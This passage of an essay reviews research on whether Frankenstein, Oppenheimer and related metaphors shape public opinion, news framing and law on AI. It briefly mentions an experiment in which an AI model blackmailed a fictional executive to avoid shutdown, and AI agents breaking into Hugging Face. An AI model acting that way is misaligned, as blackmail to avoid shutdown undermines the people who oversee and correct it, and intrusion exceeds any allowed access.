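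The beast and virus metaphors each suggest an obvious remedy. The researchers had asked 28 other people to imagine a real beast or a real virus. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to capture it and then kill or cage it, and everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it spreading. Frankenstein's monster has no agreed remedy. A reader who remembers the 1931 film may think of villagers with torches, while one who remembers the novel may think that Victor should have stayed in the room. The comparison might therefore push different people in different directions, and an experiment that averaged their answers would find very little.

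Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, found no crime effect in four experiments. They followed the design of a later study by Thibodeau and Boroditsky, *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which readers chose from a list of measures, and added a neutral version that called crime simply a problem. Their first three experiments had about 250 people each, enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not a small one, so they ran a fourth with 1,026. They scored each person from 0 to 2 by how many of their two favourite measures involved enforcement. The average was 1.05 among people who read that crime was a beast, 1.09 among those who read that it was a virus and 1.10 among those who read the neutral version.

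Two of the experiments also asked people for their preferences before they read the passage. Support for enforcement rose after reading by about the same amount whichever version people had seen, so the passage seems to have changed their minds regardless of its metaphor.

In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), Thibodeau and Boroditsky reported that opinion about crime had shifted but that the metaphors still had an influence. A German team found the effect again using open questions like those of 2011, in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*. A metaphor can probably nudge some people, but the effect is weak enough to disappear with small changes to the materials or questions.

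### Frankenstein in the news

In the study of science journalism, a frame is the storyline through which readers understand what an issue is about. The communication scholars Nisbet and Scheufele list several frames that recur across the sciences in *A typology of frames specific to science related issues*, including social progress, economic competitiveness and "Pandora's box / Frankenstein's monster / runaway science". In an interview with Big Think, Nisbet said the danger with a new technology such as nanotechnology was that the public debate would get locked into this last frame.

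The definition covers both calls for precaution against a possible catastrophe and fatalism, the idea that the path is chosen and action is futile. An article that demands a halt to AI and one that says it is too late to halt anything would therefore both count as Frankenstein stories, though the second comes close to the excuse that someone else would have built it anyway. An article could also fit the definition without mentioning anybody who made something and ran away, so a count of Frankenstein frames mostly measures alarm about technology getting out of control.

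Even by that loose standard, the frame hasn't dominated coverage of AI. *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (Chuan, Tsai and Cho, 2019) analysed 399 articles published in five newspapers between 2009 and 2018. About 53 per cent mentioned at least one benefit of AI and 48 per cent at least one risk. The paper used "Pandora's box" more narrowly, for unforeseeable risks. Journalists most often raised the technology's shortcomings, lost jobs and threats to privacy. They wrote about these risks in some detail, but were vague about unforeseeable risks, runaway technology and threats to human existence.

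In the master's thesis *From Skynet to Siri*, Obozintsev (2018) applied the full Frankenstein category to 64 items from three newspapers and a cable news network. Frankenstein and social progress were the two most common frames, but most of the coverage was favourable to AI.

Recent counts are small and hard to compare with these. *News Coverage of Artificial Intelligence in Online News* (2026) covers 44 stories from Al Jazeera English, CNN and the Singapore broadcaster CNA, and reports that the economic frame was common at Al Jazeera and CNA. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (2026), a study of British coverage of generative AI, drew its own categories from the articles, including "Human-Like" and "Revolutionary". Neither study can show whether journalists used the Frankenstein comparison more often after Nolan's film or after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

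Members of the public rarely mention either story when asked to describe AI. In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 11,790 metaphors from Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 and sorted most of them into 20 groups. The largest groups were a tool, a brain and a search engine, each with about a tenth of the answers. Robots, including the Terminator, accounted for 8 per cent. Neither Frankenstein nor the atomic bomb had its own group. The group closest to Victor's creature, with 4 per cent, compared AI to a child who learns from the people around it, and people generally meant this kindly.

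The researchers asked for the best metaphor for how AI works, which partly explains the result. Someone who thinks Altman resembles Oppenheimer could still say that ChatGPT works like a calculator. Technical problems also kept the researchers from collecting any data in July 2023, the month *Oppenheimer* opened.

People can share the worry that Frankenstein represents without naming him. In a 2025 American survey, *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, the strongest concern about AI scientists' work was that it would have unintended consequences. The survey couldn't show whether people had learned this worry from the media. Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues did find, in *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, that Americans who followed technology news were more likely to bring up Pandora's box when they talked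 about AI. But they were also more likely to bring up social progress, so they may just have had more to say.

### Experiments on AI

The closest thing to a test of the Frankenstein frame is a survey that Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues ran in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and reported in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021). All 1,936 respondents, a nationally representative sample of American adults, read a definition of AI. Some then read that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems, while others read that it "brings many dangers, will disrupt lives, and could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both, and a fourth read neither.

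On a scale of support for AI from 0 to 4, people who read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59 and those who read the frightening one averaged 2.41. People who read neither averaged 2.50 and didn't differ reliably from either group. Pictures of the Terminator and another murderous film robot had no clear effect by themselves. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw those pictures with the frightening sentence, and highest, at 2.70, among people who saw pictures of Alexa and Siri with the hopeful sentence.

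That is a small effect from a single sentence, and a whole article might have a larger one. Obozintsev tested whole articles on students and found almost no effect, except that an article containing both frames left readers feeling more positive about AI. Perhaps they trusted a hopeful article more when it also mentioned the dangers, but with so many null results, this one could easily be due to chance.

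Larger amounts of alarming material do have some effect. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. In the two experiments that used a five-point scale, this raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point.

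Hoes and Gilardi mainly wanted to know whether such headlines make people forget about bias, misinformation and lost jobs. They found no consistent sign of this. In one experiment, readers of the frightening headlines seemed to rate the impact of everyday harms a little lower, but a larger follow-up didn't replicate this. This counts against one version of the complaint that talk of rogue machines is a distraction. Garzón and Merchant argue instead that it distracts people from who owns and profits from the machines, and Hoes and Gilardi didn't ask about owners.

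One experiment did include Oppenheimer, though only incidentally. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, for example by saying that nobody understands how models "think", affects readers' views. They gave 718 Americans several pages about language models or recommendation systems, with or without such wording, and it made hardly any difference.

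To check that reading could change anyone's mind, the researchers gave another 97 people what they called a Doomsday packet. One article warned that AI might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. Another was the New York Times interview in which Hinton recalled quoting Oppenheimer. The third described an experiment in which an AI model blackmailed a fictional executive who planned to shut it down.

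These readers came away with a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less faith in safety testing. The evidence for both changes was very strong. But the packet didn't seem to change how much responsibility they assigned to developers. Before and after reading it, they ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for various harms. The results were about three times as likely if the packet had no effect on the developer's ranking as if it had one. This evidence is modest, but it counts against the hope that Oppenheimer's story will make the public hold AI companies to account.

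It doesn't test the comparison itself, though, because Oppenheimer appears in just a couple of sentences near the end of one article, and the blackmail may have made a bigger impression. Some of the harms people had to judge were also small, such as a restaurant's chatbot getting the opening hours wrong. Someone could finish the packet convinced that AI companies are risking everyone's lives and still give the same answer about the restaurant.

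### From comparison to law

A comparison could influence policy without changing public opinion, if the right official or judge took it seriously. The legal scholar Maas (2023) argues in *AI is Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors* that metaphors can affect a technology at five stages: its invention, the academic study of its effects, the political agenda, the terms of the policy debate, and the eventual law. According to Making Science Public's *AI metaphor studies an overview* (2025), he sorts 55 analogies for AI into five groups, which concern what AI is, how it works, how people relate to it, how they use it, and what unintended effects it may have.

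Maas doesn't think there is one correct analogy. The Regulatory Review's *Why Metaphors Matter in AI Law and Policy* gives some of his examples, including AI as a "critical strategic asset" and as a "generally enabling technology". Both descriptions are reasonable. But an official who thinks of AI as a strategic asset will probably want to keep it from rivals, as the Americans did with the bomb, while one who thinks of it as an enabling technology may want to spread it as widely as possible. Maas wants policymakers to notice when they make such a choice.

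It is hard to tell whether an analogy changed a law or was only added for effect. The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, for example, would have made just as much sense without its reference to Frankenstein's monster. American officials who call their AI plans a Manhattan Project may have got the idea of a huge national programme from the bomb, or they may have already wanted one and picked the most impressive name for it. Coffelt and Djandji (2022) argue in *Mutant metaphors* that calling the omicron strain of Covid a "Frankenstein variant" helped to build support for travel bans. But governments had also banned travel in early 2020, before omicron appeared.

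In a remark that Willison (2024) posted on his blog, the investor James Cham called *Frankenstein* a terrific book that captured people's fears but "didn't help anyone really come up with better policies for dealing with electricity". He worried that many AI critics were doing the same thing.

Cham is right that fear is a poor guide to the details. But electricity is an unfair test, because there was no public supply to regulate until the 1880s, more than sixty years after Shelley published the novel. By then the urgent questions were about matters such as insulation, which no novel could have answered. The novel is more relevant to who should pay when a badly insulated wire kills someone, though lawmakers could settle that without the novel.

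A dispute in Cambridge, Massachusetts, is a better test. In 1976 Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that combined genes from different organisms, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, objected. *A Controversy On Tape* recounts that people still associate the dispute with Frankenstein because of Vellucci. The city council suspended the riskier experiments and appointed a board of local residents, who spent months questioning scientists on both sides. The board recommended allowing the work with extra precautions, which the council made law in 1977.

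At least one Frankenstein comparison preceded a sensible policy. The comparison may have helped get the council's attention, but the residents wrote their recommendations after learning about the experiments. Vellucci had also been quarrelling with Harvard for years and might well have objected anyway.

### Scientists and AI developers

Some scientists dislike the Frankenstein story. In *What Scientists Can Do To Fight The Frankenstein Myth*, the physicist Dresselhaus was alarmed when President Clinton said that science should serve humanity "and not the other way around", because it reminded her of the monster turning on its maker. In interviews for *Gene drive communication*, some researchers who work on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread themselves through a wild population, recalled journalists writing about "Franken-mosquitoes" to get people interested. One researcher thought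 *The Sorcerer's Apprentice* was a much better comparison, since a gene drive is a process that someone may start and be unable to stop. Norbert Wiener preferred the same story for learning machines.

These are opinions about how outsiders talk, and they don't show that any scientist has designed an experiment differently because of Frankenstein. The evidence about AI developers is no better. Hinton stopped repeating Oppenheimer's line about technically sweet work, but he had probably already changed his mind about the danger.

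No published experiment seems to have tested whether comparing AI developers to Frankenstein or Oppenheimer changes whom people blame or which laws they support. Researchers could do this without much difficulty by describing the same AI accident to everyone and changing only the opening sentence, so that it likens the developer to a man who abandoned his creature, a man who built a weapon for his government, or nobody. Ideally, they would also ask people what they think Victor Frankenstein did wrong, since their other answers may depend on it.

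Testing whether either story changes what developers do would be harder, because few companies would let researchers experiment on their staff. At Anthropic, Amodei gave new employees a history of the atomic bomb, but he gave it to all of them, which left no group without the book for comparison. Giving it to a random half would have allowed a rough comparison, although some employees would probably have shared their copies and weakened it.
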